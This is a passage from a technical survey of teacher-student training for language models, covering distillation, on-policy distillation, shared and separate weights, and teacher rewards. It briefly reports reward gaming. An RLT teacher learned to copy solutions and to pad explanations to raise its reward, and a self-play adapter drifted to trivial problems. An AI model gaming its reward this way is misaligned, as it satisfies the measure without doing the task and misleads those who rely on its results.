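Every edit in a set gets the same reward, R. If one of 64 exercises has a wrong answer, a high reward makes it more probable along with the 63 good ones. Over many sets, the harmful exercise should appear more often in those with low rewards, but this pattern may take many training runs to emerge. SEAL has the same problem with a long list of implications, so giving the teacher its own weights doesn't cause the problem or solve it.

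### Earlier teachers that learned from a student

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach*, set out a broad version of the teacher-student problem before large language models were common. Their teacher can choose three things:

- the training data;
- the loss function, which measures the student's errors during training;
- the hypothesis space, meaning the set of functions the student can learn, such as linear functions.

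The experiments tested only the choice of training data. The students were small networks that classified images or film reviews, and the teacher was a three-layer network that chose which examples to keep from each random batch. The teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, and the students with ordinary supervised learning.

The teacher received a summary of the student's progress, including the number of batches so far, the student's average past loss and its validation accuracy. It also received features of each example, such as the student's current loss on it and the probability the student gave to each class. The student's weights were not part of its input.

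The teacher was rewarded for how quickly the student learned. If the student first reached a chosen accuracy on held-out data at batch t, the teacher received −log(t/T), where T was the maximum number of batches. Reaching the threshold after half the batches gave a reward of about 0.69, and after a tenth of them about 2.30. All the teacher's choices during the run shared this reward. Because the students were small, Fan and colleagues could train one for a whole run before updating the teacher, instead of judging the teacher after one step.

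With the trained teacher, a new student reached about 96% accuracy on handwritten digits using roughly 45% of the data it would otherwise have needed. On a set of small colour photographs, a student needed about half the usual data. A teacher trained with a simple network on digits also sped up the training of a much deeper network on the photographs. This was possible because the same kinds of features could describe both students.

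On images, the teacher increasingly discarded easy examples and kept hard ones, while on film reviews it began with easy examples and moved towards harder ones. A fixed easy-to-hard rule would have suited only the reviews.

Abdelrahman and Wang (2021) object in *Learning Data Teaching Strategies Via Knowledge Tracing* that this approach needs hand-designed features and a suitable accuracy threshold for each task. Their system trains a third model to predict the student's loss on each example and to keep a record of the student's performance on different underlying concepts. The teacher uses this record to decide how much of the next batch should come from each class. It also receives rewards throughout training, without a threshold. Reinforcement learning again trains only the teacher. The system outperformed earlier methods on four tasks, including film recommendation and image classification.

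In these systems the teacher picks from existing examples. Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built *DataEnvGym*, a testbed for teachers that write new ones. In each round, the system tests the student, gives the teacher the results, generates data and fine-tunes the student on it. They describe this as a sequential decision problem, with the student's improvement as the reward. But their main teacher was GPT-4o following a prompt, and they didn't use reinforcement learning to train either the teacher or the student. The students had between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

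The experiments are most useful for testing what information the teacher needs. In the least structured version, the teacher received either the student's errors or random training examples.

| Task and student | Before teaching | Teacher saw random examples | Teacher saw the student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images, PaliGemma 3B | 44.18% | 43.48% | 47.90% |
| Mathematics, Gemma 2 2B | 15.78% | 19.78% | 23.44% |
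| Programming, Llama 3 8B | 16.50% | 16.50% | 18.91% |

The average gain was 4.60 points with the student's errors and 1.10 without them. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the teacher reduced the gain with errors to 0.77 points, so information about the student was not enough if the teacher wrote poor material.

Khan and colleagues also tried organising the data by skill. One version reported the student's results for each skill, and another arranged skills such as algebra in a tree with more specific subskills. In the tree version, the teacher chose whether to add subskills or shift data between existing ones. These versions are easier for a person to inspect and control, but their average gains were smaller, at 3.15 and 3.32 points. The tree version, however, gave the best result on questions about images.

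### Shared and separate weights in the same method

Three groups have run one method both ways, and their results conflict.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to use software tools. The teacher writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call, and the student tries to produce that call. Both are trained by reinforcement learning. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (Yu, Lee and Feng, 2026) also trains both roles this way, on negotiation and on optimisation problems that the student solves by writing code. Both systems reward the teacher for setting tasks of suitable difficulty.

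| System and starting model | Test | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-R0, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Average accuracy on five tool-use benchmarks | 30.42% | 47.84% |
| STRETCH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy on optimisation problems | 63.6% | 55.6% |
| STRETCH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy on optimisation problems | 54.8% | 52.6% |

In Tool-R0, the starting model scored 24.85%, so sharing weights eliminated most of the gain. A student with a separate teacher whose weights were frozen scored 41.65%, higher than the shared model. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two roles. The teacher needs to explore many possible requests, while the student needs to make precise tool calls, and updates for one can undo progress on the other. The ranking of the three versions fits this explanation, but accuracy alone cannot confirm it.

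For both starting models in STRETCH, sharing one adapter between the roles worked better than using separate adapters, and it also raised the success rate in negotiation. This may be because STRETCH also fine-tunes the shared model, after each pass through the data, on the best questions and best solutions from both roles. Without this replay, the shared Qwen model scored 44.7%, below the version with separate adapters, and its outputs lost their required format.

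The training schedules differ too. Tool-R0 trains the teacher for 50 steps before turning to the student, whereas STRETCH switches roles after every update. If Acikgoz and colleagues also used the 50-step schedule for their shared version, the model had much longer to forget one role while learning the other.

PopuLoRA offers a third comparison. It builds on *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a single model writes and solves programming problems, a Python interpreter checks the answers, and reinforcement learning trains both roles. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues used one adapter for both roles, it soon solved nearly everything it proposed, and its programs kept getting simpler. By step 100 they included a function that just multiplied its input by three. Using one teacher adapter and one student adapter prevented this and beat the single adapter on most benchmarks.

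This comparison is unusually direct because the reward formula and starting model stay the same. However, each adapter receives as many updates as the single adapter, so the pair receives twice as many in total. PopuLoRA's headline results, such as 69.8% against 59.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, are weaker evidence about the effect of separate weights, because they come from four teachers and four students and a procedure that regularly replaces the weakest adapters.

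When only the solving role was trained in *Absolute Zero*, and the current model was just prompted to write problems, overall performance fell by only 1.4 points. *Absolute Zero* suggests that training the teacher may have helped so little because the two roles interfere with each other. In Tool-R0, where the teacher had its own weights, freezing it lowered performance by 6.19 points. The tasks and models are too different to attribute that contrast to weight sharing.

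These experiments all reward the teacher for difficulty, so none of them isolates the effect of separate weights when the teacher is rewarded for measured improvement. A clean test would run a method with that reward twice, keeping the edit format, replay, schedule and total compute the same and changing only whether the teacher and student share weights. Comparing SEAL with SOAR isn't enough, because they also differ in their tasks, edits and how the student trains.

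## Distillation, or learning from a fixed teacher

Distillation also uses a teacher and a student with separate weights, but the teacher is already trained and only the student learns. Training brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's. The original version doesn't use reinforcement learning.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Averaging the predictions of several neural networks usually improves accuracy, but running all of them for every user takes a lot of computation. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained one smaller network to reproduce the averaged predictions, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators.

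Zweiger and colleagues cite Hinton and colleagues for the teacher-student split, although Hinton and colleagues call the two models "cumbersome" and "distilled". *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis also from 2015, lists "teacher-student models" among several names for related ideas, along with model compression and mimicking models.

### Softened probabilities

A classifier computes a score zᵢ, or logit, for each class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

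qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes.

This helps because the probabilities of wrong answers contain useful information. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier is unlikely to mistake it for a garbage truck, and much less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The label "car" doesn't include this difference. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of wrong answers are often too small to affect training much, so they raise the temperature of both models during distillation and return the student to 1 afterwards.

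Suppose a trained teacher and a partly trained student both classify the photograph:

| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 3 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student's logits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 3 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |

Let p be the teacher's probabilities and q the student's, both at temperature T. The loss is

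L = T² × H(p, q) + w × H(y, q₁), where H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ.

Here y is the distribution with all its probability on the correct label, q₁ is the student's output at a temperature of 1, and w is a weight. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the correct label had much less weight than the teacher's probabilities. The factor T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when the temperature changes, because the gradient of H(p, q) shrinks in proportion to 1/T².

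In the example, H(p, q) is 0.886. Its lowest possible value is 0.832, which the student reaches when q equals p. The gradient of H(p, q) with respect to each student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, which is −0.030 for car, −0.011 for garbage truck and +0.041 for carrot. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, so it raises the logits for car and garbage truck and lowers the one for carrot. If the student trained on the correct label alone, the gradients would be −0.091, +0.045 and +0.045, and training would lower the logits for garbage truck and carrot equally.

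On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. After distillation from the large network at a temperature of 20, the smaller network made 74. Only the large network was trained on slightly shifted images, so the smaller one must have learned some of its robustness to shifts from the large network's probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the student's training images. After training, they used the test set to choose how much to raise the student's overall tendency to answer "3". With this adjustment, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

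### What each objective measures

Distillation trains the student weights θ to minimize L(θ, φ), with the teacher's weights φ fixed. Teacher-student self-improvement instead trains φ to maximize the average of R(θ′(X), D), the updated student's score on the target set.

Distillation scores the student by how closely it matches the teacher, so a student that reproduces all of the teacher's mistakes has the lowest possible loss, apart from the small term for the correct label. Teacher-student self-improvement scores the teacher by its effect on the student, so SOAR's student does not have to resemble its teacher at all.

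In the earlier example, the student is a single number and the best lesson is 10. Distillation would aim to bring the student to 10, while teacher-student self-improvement uses the lesson only to move the student to 1.

People who use distillation measure the student's accuracy on real tasks after training, but they don't use the result to update the teacher's weights. Dataset distillation, despite its name, is closer to teacher-student self-improvement, because it evaluates a small set of training examples by how well a student trained on them performs.

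### Training on the teacher's text

For a language model, the classes are the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, so the same loss can apply at every position in a text. A simpler method is to sample text from the teacher and use it for supervised fine-tuning. The student then trains only on the tokens the teacher chose, not on the probabilities of the others, but over many samples the token frequencies reflect those probabilities. Because this method needs only the teacher's text, Zweiger and colleagues could use GPT-4.1 as a teacher. The student may also pick up traits of the teacher that seem unrelated to the text.

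A student that trains only on the teacher's text practises continuing that text, but in use it has to continue its own. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. Suppose each token the student writes has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of departing from what the teacher would write. The chance that a 3,000-token solution contains no departure is then 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After a departure, the student has to continue from unfamiliar text, and its training included no examples of how to recover.

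On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. The teacher then gives a probability for each token the student chose. Let hₜ be the problem together with everything the student has written before token yₜ. The signal for that token is

Aₜ = log π_φ(yₜ | hₜ) − log π_θ(yₜ | hₜ).

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the signal is log 3, or about +1.10, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 1%, the signal is about −3.00, and training makes it less probable.

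The loss is the sum of −Aₜ, averaged over texts the student writes. This is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the student to the teacher, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Reverse KL mainly penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not write. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises forward KL, which mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to things the teacher would write.

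The signal Aₜ can serve as a reward in a policy gradient, so on-policy distillation looks much like reinforcement learning of the student. The difference is that the reward comes from the teacher, which scores every token. A 3,000-token solution therefore gets 3,000 rewards, rather than the single one it would get from a check of the final answer.

Two recent comparisons disagree on how much this helps. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on mathematics problems improved its average accuracy across eight benchmarks from 22.5% to 30.8% with GRPO, and to 39.4% with on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. In *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026), distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher only matched GRPO for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, at 27.5%, and fell 1.2 points short for a 4-billion-parameter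 student. In that comparison, however, GRPO used eight responses per problem and distillation used one.

### When the teacher is a copy of the student

The teacher can be the same size as the student. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) includes an experiment in which both were versions of FLAN-T5 Large. The teacher had trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and scored 20.5%. The student had not, and scored 14.4%. After distillation, the student scored higher than the teacher, and did best when it trained on its own text.

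If both models start with the same weights, the teacher needs some other advantage. One option is to give it information that the student cannot see, such as a worked solution. The student then learns to answer as it would if it could see the solution.

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, use this approach without any problems or answers from people. Given a topic such as abstract algebra, a model writes a question, a rationale and an answer. Two filters then remove unsuitable questions:

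- The model solves the question again in a fresh context, and then solves a paraphrase of it. If either answer differs from the original, the question is discarded.
- The current student attempts the question several times. If every attempt gives the original answer, the question is discarded as too easy.

The student answers the remaining questions without help. The teacher reads the same response with the rationale and answer in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. Sick and colleagues measure the mismatch with a skewed Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model with a mixture of the two. This divergence has an upper limit, so a token to which one model gives almost no probability cannot dominate the update.

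After each update, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

φₖ = (1 − β) φₖ₋₁ + β θₖ.

With β = 0.01, for example, the teacher is roughly an average of the student's last 100 versions. Averaging stops one bad batch from immediately distorting the signal for the next. The average is also more accurate than the student, so Sick and colleagues use it as the final model.

They compared three ways of training Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, with the same self-written questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitated the generated answers. In GRPO, it received rewards for matching them, and in self-distillation, the teacher was given the answers.

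| | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), without reasoning first | Average of four benchmarks, with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 58.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.3% | 60.3% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Self-distillation | 47.7% | 63.0% |

The model already scored 69.9% on MMLU when it reasoned first, and self-distillation raised this by only 1.2 points. Much of the 10-point gain when it answered without reasoning may therefore come from better access to knowledge already in the model. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only amplify existing knowledge.

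Most of the MMLU gain came from the extra information. Accuracy was 40.6% without it and 40.2% with material from a different question on the same topic. Self-distillation also tolerated mistakes fairly well. When Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones, it reached 40.8%, while supervised fine-tuning fell to 33.1%. The teacher can partly disregard a wrong answer in its prompt, but supervised fine-tuning trains the student to imitate that answer.

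This setup shares some features with SOAR: one model writes problems for another to learn from, and adapts them to what the student can do. But neither model is trained with reinforcement learning, and there is no outer loop. The teacher adapts its problems to the student whether or not the student has improved.

### Does a better solver make a better teacher?

A natural choice of teacher for distillation is the model with the highest score. Wu, Xiao and colleagues tested this choice in September 2026 in *Learning to Learn from Context*, using CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require a model to apply rules and facts from a long document. A response counts as correct only if it meets every item on a checklist.

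The training material started as 3,515 public documents, with names and numbers changed so that a teacher could not answer from memory. Three teachers then wrote reasoning and answers for about 9,600 generated questions. The student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 13.7% before supervised fine-tuning on this material.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score after fine-tuning | Student's score after further reinforcement learning | Median reasoning length in tokens, teacher and student |
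|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | No result | 3,764 and 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 24.6% | 7,850 and 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 24.5% | 2,821 and 2,936 |

Kimi-K3 was the best solver but produced the weakest student. The best student came from Qwen3.8-2.4T, the second-best solver. Kimi-K3 scored 6 points higher than GLM-5.2 as a solver, but its student was no better. The two students differ by only about two tasks, which is too small a gap to show that Kimi-K3 is the worse teacher.

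Wu and colleagues think reasoning length explains this. Each student reasoned for about as long as its teacher, but Kimi-K3's student did not learn to use a short chain of reasoning as well as its teacher did. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour helping to install a doorbell and brush off personal questions. When asked about a lost screw and whether the neighbour might have a spare at home, Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and missed the personal part of the question. The student of Qwen3.8-2.4T reasoned for 408 tokens, checked the instructions one by one and passed. Both teachers also passed.

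A later experiment also suggests that the length of reasoning matters. When Wu and colleagues penalised long reasoning during reinforcement learning, the median length fell to about 4,000 tokens and the score fell from 24.6% to 20.9%, close to the scores of the two students with short reasoning. Still, the three teachers differ in many ways besides the length of their reasoning.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded each student for the share of checklist items it met reduced the gap between the students taught by Qwen3.8-2.4T and GLM-5.2 from 3.0 points to 0.1. The choice of teacher may therefore matter less if the student can later practise on the same kind of task. But on CL-bench Life, a related benchmark about everyday situations, the gap grew from 2.2 points to 4.7.

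### Choosing a teacher by its phrasing

*From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a way to choose a teacher without training a student. Each candidate teacher explains a sample of problems in its own words. The untrained student then assigns a probability to each of the first 100 tokens of every explanation. The method selects the teacher with the lowest average loss, meaning the one whose phrasing the student predicts best.

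To test this, they had six teachers solve the same 1,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of solutions. Students of teachers with higher rephrasing losses generally did worse. The loss on the opening of the teacher's actual reasoning was a much poorer guide:

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks | Student's loss on the opening of the teacher's reasoning |
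|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 43.6% | 1.30 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 37.3% | 1.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 34.4% | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT | 24.9% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14.7% | 1.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 1.77 |

The correlation between the two columns is only about −0.14. Jin and colleagues argue that unfamiliar wording hurts the student, because adapting to a new style diverts training from the mathematics, while unfamiliar reasoning may be what the student needs to learn. Selecting for low loss on that reasoning would therefore favour teachers that add little.

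A comparison of six teachers on one student is weak evidence for a general rule. QwQ-32B and the student both come from the Qwen2.5 generation, which could explain the familiar phrasing and the good result. But sharing a developer with the student did not guarantee a good result, since Qwen3.6-27B was one of the two worst teachers.

Jin and colleagues also describe two methods that need more computation and require full solutions from every candidate teacher. GRACE computes the student's gradients on the teacher's solutions and measures how large and varied they are. Local Naturalness measures the probability the student assigns to each short step, given only the text just before that step. All these methods keep the teachers' weights fixed, whereas RLT trains its teacher with a reward that includes a related measure.

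### Large teachers and small students

A student may also be too small to reproduce what its teacher does, a problem known as the capacity gap. Hinton and colleagues saw an early form of it on MNIST. For students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher or lower ones.

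At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching all the teacher's logits, including those of classes to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. At lower temperatures, these classes matter much less. Hinton and colleagues conclude that a student too small to learn everything may do better if it ignores some of the detail.

With language models, the detail can be a way of reasoning. A short chain of reasoning that is enough for Kimi-K3 may leave out steps that a smaller model needs to write down. Chen and Pang argue more generally that a strong solver is not necessarily a good teacher, citing *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Yuetai Li and colleagues, 2025).

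### Whether the teacher's advice helps

On-policy distillation assumes that tokens to which the teacher assigns higher probability are better for the student. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, tested this on 30,000 steps from a 1.7-billion-parameter student's solutions to mathematics problems. For each step, they had the student finish the problem 128 times from just before the step, 128 times after its own original step, and 128 times after a step from a 4-billion-parameter teacher instead.

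| | Student's own step | Teacher's step |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that originally succeeded | +3.2 points | +0.7 points |
| Solutions that originally failed | −2.1 points | +6.4 points |

The figures are changes in the student's success rate when it continues from after the step rather than from before it. On average, the teacher's steps helped most when the student was going wrong. Part of this pattern is expected, because successful solutions are more likely to contain good steps, and a student that is already doing well has less room to improve.

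The teacher's probabilities were a poor guide to which of the student's own steps were useful. In successful solutions, the steps to which the teacher gave higher probability tended to be slightly less useful (correlation −0.10). In failed solutions, they tended to be slightly more useful (+0.09). He and Li therefore propose using ordinary rewards on successful solutions and distillation on failed ones.

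Their measurement is close to a test of whether the teacher improves the student, but the student has the same weights for both success rates. Like the reward for Sherpa's tutor, it measures help within a single attempt.

### A teacher that practises on the student's partial solutions

Ma and colleagues found that teachers are worse at finishing a student's work than at solving a problem from the start. Before distillation begins, their method, Prep-OPD (October 2026), trains the teacher to finish a student's work.

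The student first attempts a set of problems, and Ma and colleagues cut its solutions off at different points. The teacher must continue each one without changing the student's text. It receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and GRPO uses this reward to update the teacher's weights. After 128 training steps, the weights stay fixed.

The student then learns by on-policy distillation. In the full version, the teacher also writes some of the text. It does so when its most probable next token is one that typically begins a second thought, such as "wait", and the student's five most probable tokens include no such token. The teacher writes a short continuation, and the student carries on from there.

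Ma and colleagues compared this teacher with the original model and with one trained with reinforcement learning to solve whole problems. All figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Teacher | Teacher solves from the start | Teacher continues the student's work | Student after standard distillation | Student when the teacher also takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
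| Reinforcement learning on whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 45.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on partial solutions | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% | 47.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on whole problems improved the teacher's problem-solving by 3.8 points but did not help its student. Training the teacher on partial solutions instead produced a slightly weaker solver but a better student. The student's advantage held in all three runs with different random seeds, and averaged 2.2 points when the teachers also took over some of the writing.

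The teacher could also teach a student it had not been trained on. Ma and colleagues trained it only on partial solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter student, then used it without further training to teach a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The smaller student reached 30.8%, compared with 29.6% for the best competing method.

The teacher's reward does not depend on any of these results, because its training ends before the student's begins. A continuation that reaches the right answer through a step far beyond the student receives a reward of 1, and so does one that uses a step the student could learn. Ma and colleagues show that skill at finishing a student's work is associated with better teaching, but their outer loop optimises only for finishing the work.

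### A teacher that learns from the student's attempts

Chen and Pang, also writing in October 2026, update the teacher while the student is learning. They start from Residual Advantage, a method that combines distillation with RL from verifiable rewards. This method gives every token in a response the same score by checking the final answer, then uses the teacher's probabilities to shift some of that credit between tokens.

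Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) the student's. The score for a token a is

A(a) = d(a) − Σᵥ q(v) d(v), where d(v) = p(v) − q(v).

Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the teacher gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. Their scores are −0.21, +0.09 and +0.39. The middle token gets a positive score even though the two models agree on it, because the teacher gives the student's most likely token a much lower probability than the student does. Chen and Pang subtract the average score over the response, multiply by a weight and add the result to the score from the answer check. The response's average score therefore depends only on whether the answer was right.

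These scores cannot become extremely large when the teacher gives a token almost no probability, unlike the log ratio in standard on-policy distillation. When Chen and Pang added stronger guidance by also training the student directly on the teacher's most probable token, average accuracy fell by about 2 points.

An extended version, Co-RA, also trains the teacher with reinforcement learning, by updating a low-rank adapter. The teacher learns from the same batch of responses as the student. The update raises the probability the teacher assigns to tokens in the student's correct responses and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones. The updated teacher then scores the next batch.

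| Student's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| GRPO with a fixed teacher | 29.9% | 37.6% |
| GRPO with an updated teacher | 31.1% | 38.6% |

Updating the teacher added between 1.0 and 1.5 points in all four settings that Chen and Pang tested, which included a second reinforcement learning algorithm. With the updated teacher, pass@8 rose in four of twelve comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in six. The updated teachers became 0.8 to 2.3 points worse at solving problems themselves so, as in Prep-OPD, the more effective teacher was not the stronger problem solver.

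Co-RA's teacher learns throughout the student's training, but its reward depends on whether the student's responses were correct before the update, not on whether the student improved afterward. If the teacher's guidance makes the student worse, the next batch will contain fewer correct responses, but the teacher's update will only make those correct responses more probable. Nothing in the update links the decline to the guidance. To reward the teacher for improvement, Chen and Pang would have to test the student again after it had learned from the guidance and base the reward on the change.

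## Rewarding a teacher without training the student

To test whether an edit improves a student, the outer loop has to train a copy of the student on it, which is why SEAL needed so much compute. Many systems avoid this training by rewarding the teacher for something they can measure without changing the student's weights, such as how well the student follows an explanation or how often it solves a problem. These rewards are useful only if they predict what the student would learn from the edit.

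### Explanations that a student can follow

The RLTs of Cetin and colleagues receive a question and its solution, and write an explanation that connects them. Because an RLT already has the solution and different explanations earn different rewards, it can learn even from problems it could not solve on its own.

Reinforcement learning trains only the teacher, while a frozen student scores each explanation. Let q be the question, s the solution and t the explanation. The reward is

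r = r_solution − λ × r_steps.

The term r_solution measures how probable the student finds the solution after reading the question and the explanation. It is the average of

log π_θ(sⱼ | q, t, s₁ … sⱼ₋₁)

over the tokens sⱼ of the solution, plus α times the lowest of these values.

The term r_steps measures how improbable the explanation would seem to a student that had only the question. It is the average of

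KL(π_φ(· | q, s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ‖ π_θ(· | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

over the positions i in the explanation, plus α times the highest of these values. The teacher has the solution in its prompt here and the student does not. The divergence is large wherever the teacher strongly favours a token that the student would rarely choose. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

Suppose a step-by-step explanation gives the solution tokens an average log-probability of −0.5, with an average divergence of 0.2. A second explanation just copies out the solution. Language models tend to repeat text they have just read, so the average log-probability rises to −0.05, but the student would have given a low probability to an answer that appears without any reasoning, so the divergence is 1.0. Leaving out the small α terms, the rewards are −1.1 for the step-by-step explanation and −3.05 for the copy. Without the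 divergence penalty, they would be −0.5 and −0.05, and the copy would get the higher reward.

Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher without the penalty, and it did learn to repeat the solution. Students fine-tuned on its output averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% before any training and 49.5% with the full reward.

The formula includes the lowest and highest values because an average over a long explanation can hide one impossible step. When Cetin and colleagues removed them, the teacher padded its explanations by restating earlier steps, which reduced the effect of difficult steps on the average. The explanations became almost twice as long as the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning used for comparison, and the student's average score fell to 47.4%.

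### How well RLT explanations teach

The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO for 125 steps on about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. It then wrote explanations of the same problems, and the students trained on these with supervised fine-tuning. The main comparison is with students trained on the same questions with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, wrote and another model cleaned up.

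| Student and training material | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| 7B, DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| 7B, RLT explanations | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 32B, before training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
| 32B, DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| 32B, RLT explanations | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

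AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so each 3.3-point gap in that column is a single problem. For the 32-billion-parameter student, that one problem accounts for about 1.1 points of the 1.8-point lead. The 7-billion-parameter student has a more convincing advantage on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each student answered each question only once. Read cautiously, these results suggest that the small teacher's explanations were at least as useful as R1's reasoning, even though the teacher is about a hundredth of R1's size. The lead was larger when students trained on only 1,000 problems, at 47.4% against 42.4% for the smaller student and 71.4% against 65.6% for the larger one.

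R1 contributed indirectly to the RLT results. Before reinforcement learning, the teacher learned its new format from examples in the R1 dataset, and the student that scored its explanations had already been trained on that dataset. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a small teacher would do without help from a larger model.

Another comparison keeps the teacher's size fixed and changes its reward. Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher in the usual way, by rewarding correct answers, and fine-tuned a student on its reasoning. After its own reinforcement learning, the student averaged 38.6%, below the 40.8% it reached with reinforcement learning alone. The average rose to 43.9% when GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the teacher's reasoning, and to 50.5% when the student started from RLT explanations instead.

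To test whether the reward predicts learning, Cetin and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each problem from the teacher before its reinforcement learning. They ranked each problem's explanations by reward and put the highest-reward ones in one dataset, the second-highest in another, and so on. They fine-tuned a new student on each of the 16 datasets. The correlation between a dataset's reward rank and its student's score was above 0.89. Training on the top-ranked dataset gave about 90% of the improvement that students got from training on R1's reasoning.

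This is good evidence for the reward because it uses the scores of students that had been trained. But all 16 datasets came from a teacher that had not learned to increase its reward. A trained teacher can produce texts unlike any of them, as the teacher that copied solutions did.

The teacher's skill also carried over to a new task, the countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Without further training, the teacher wrote explanations for 16,000 solved puzzles, and a student fine-tuned on those explanations outperformed a model trained directly on the game with reinforcement learning.

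Scoring an explanation takes little compute because the student only has to read it. Writing the long explanations took more than 90% of the teacher's training time. Sakana AI, where Cetin and colleagues work, says the 32-billion-parameter student trained in under a day on one machine, compared with months for conventional reinforcement learning on the same hardware. But the method needs a solution for every problem, so it can't supply new problems.

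### Why a 50% solve rate earns the most

When the teacher writes the problems, the most common cheap reward is the difficulty reward, calculated from several attempts by the student.

Suppose the student solves a problem with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is p, and the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance, p(1 − p), has slope 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.5, where the variance reaches its maximum of 0.25. The variance is zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

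The variance also determines how strongly the problem can change the student. In the simplest case, the student's success probability depends on a single number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of the mean reward with respect to z is then p(1 − p), which is the variance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which leaves √(p(1 − p)). Both peak at p = 0.5, but the GRPO version falls more slowly on either side. At p = 0.1, the plain gradient is 36% of its maximum and the GRPO version is 60% of its maximum.

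In practice, GRPO also needs a group of G attempts to contain both successes and failures, which happens with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

For eight attempts, this is about 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.01.

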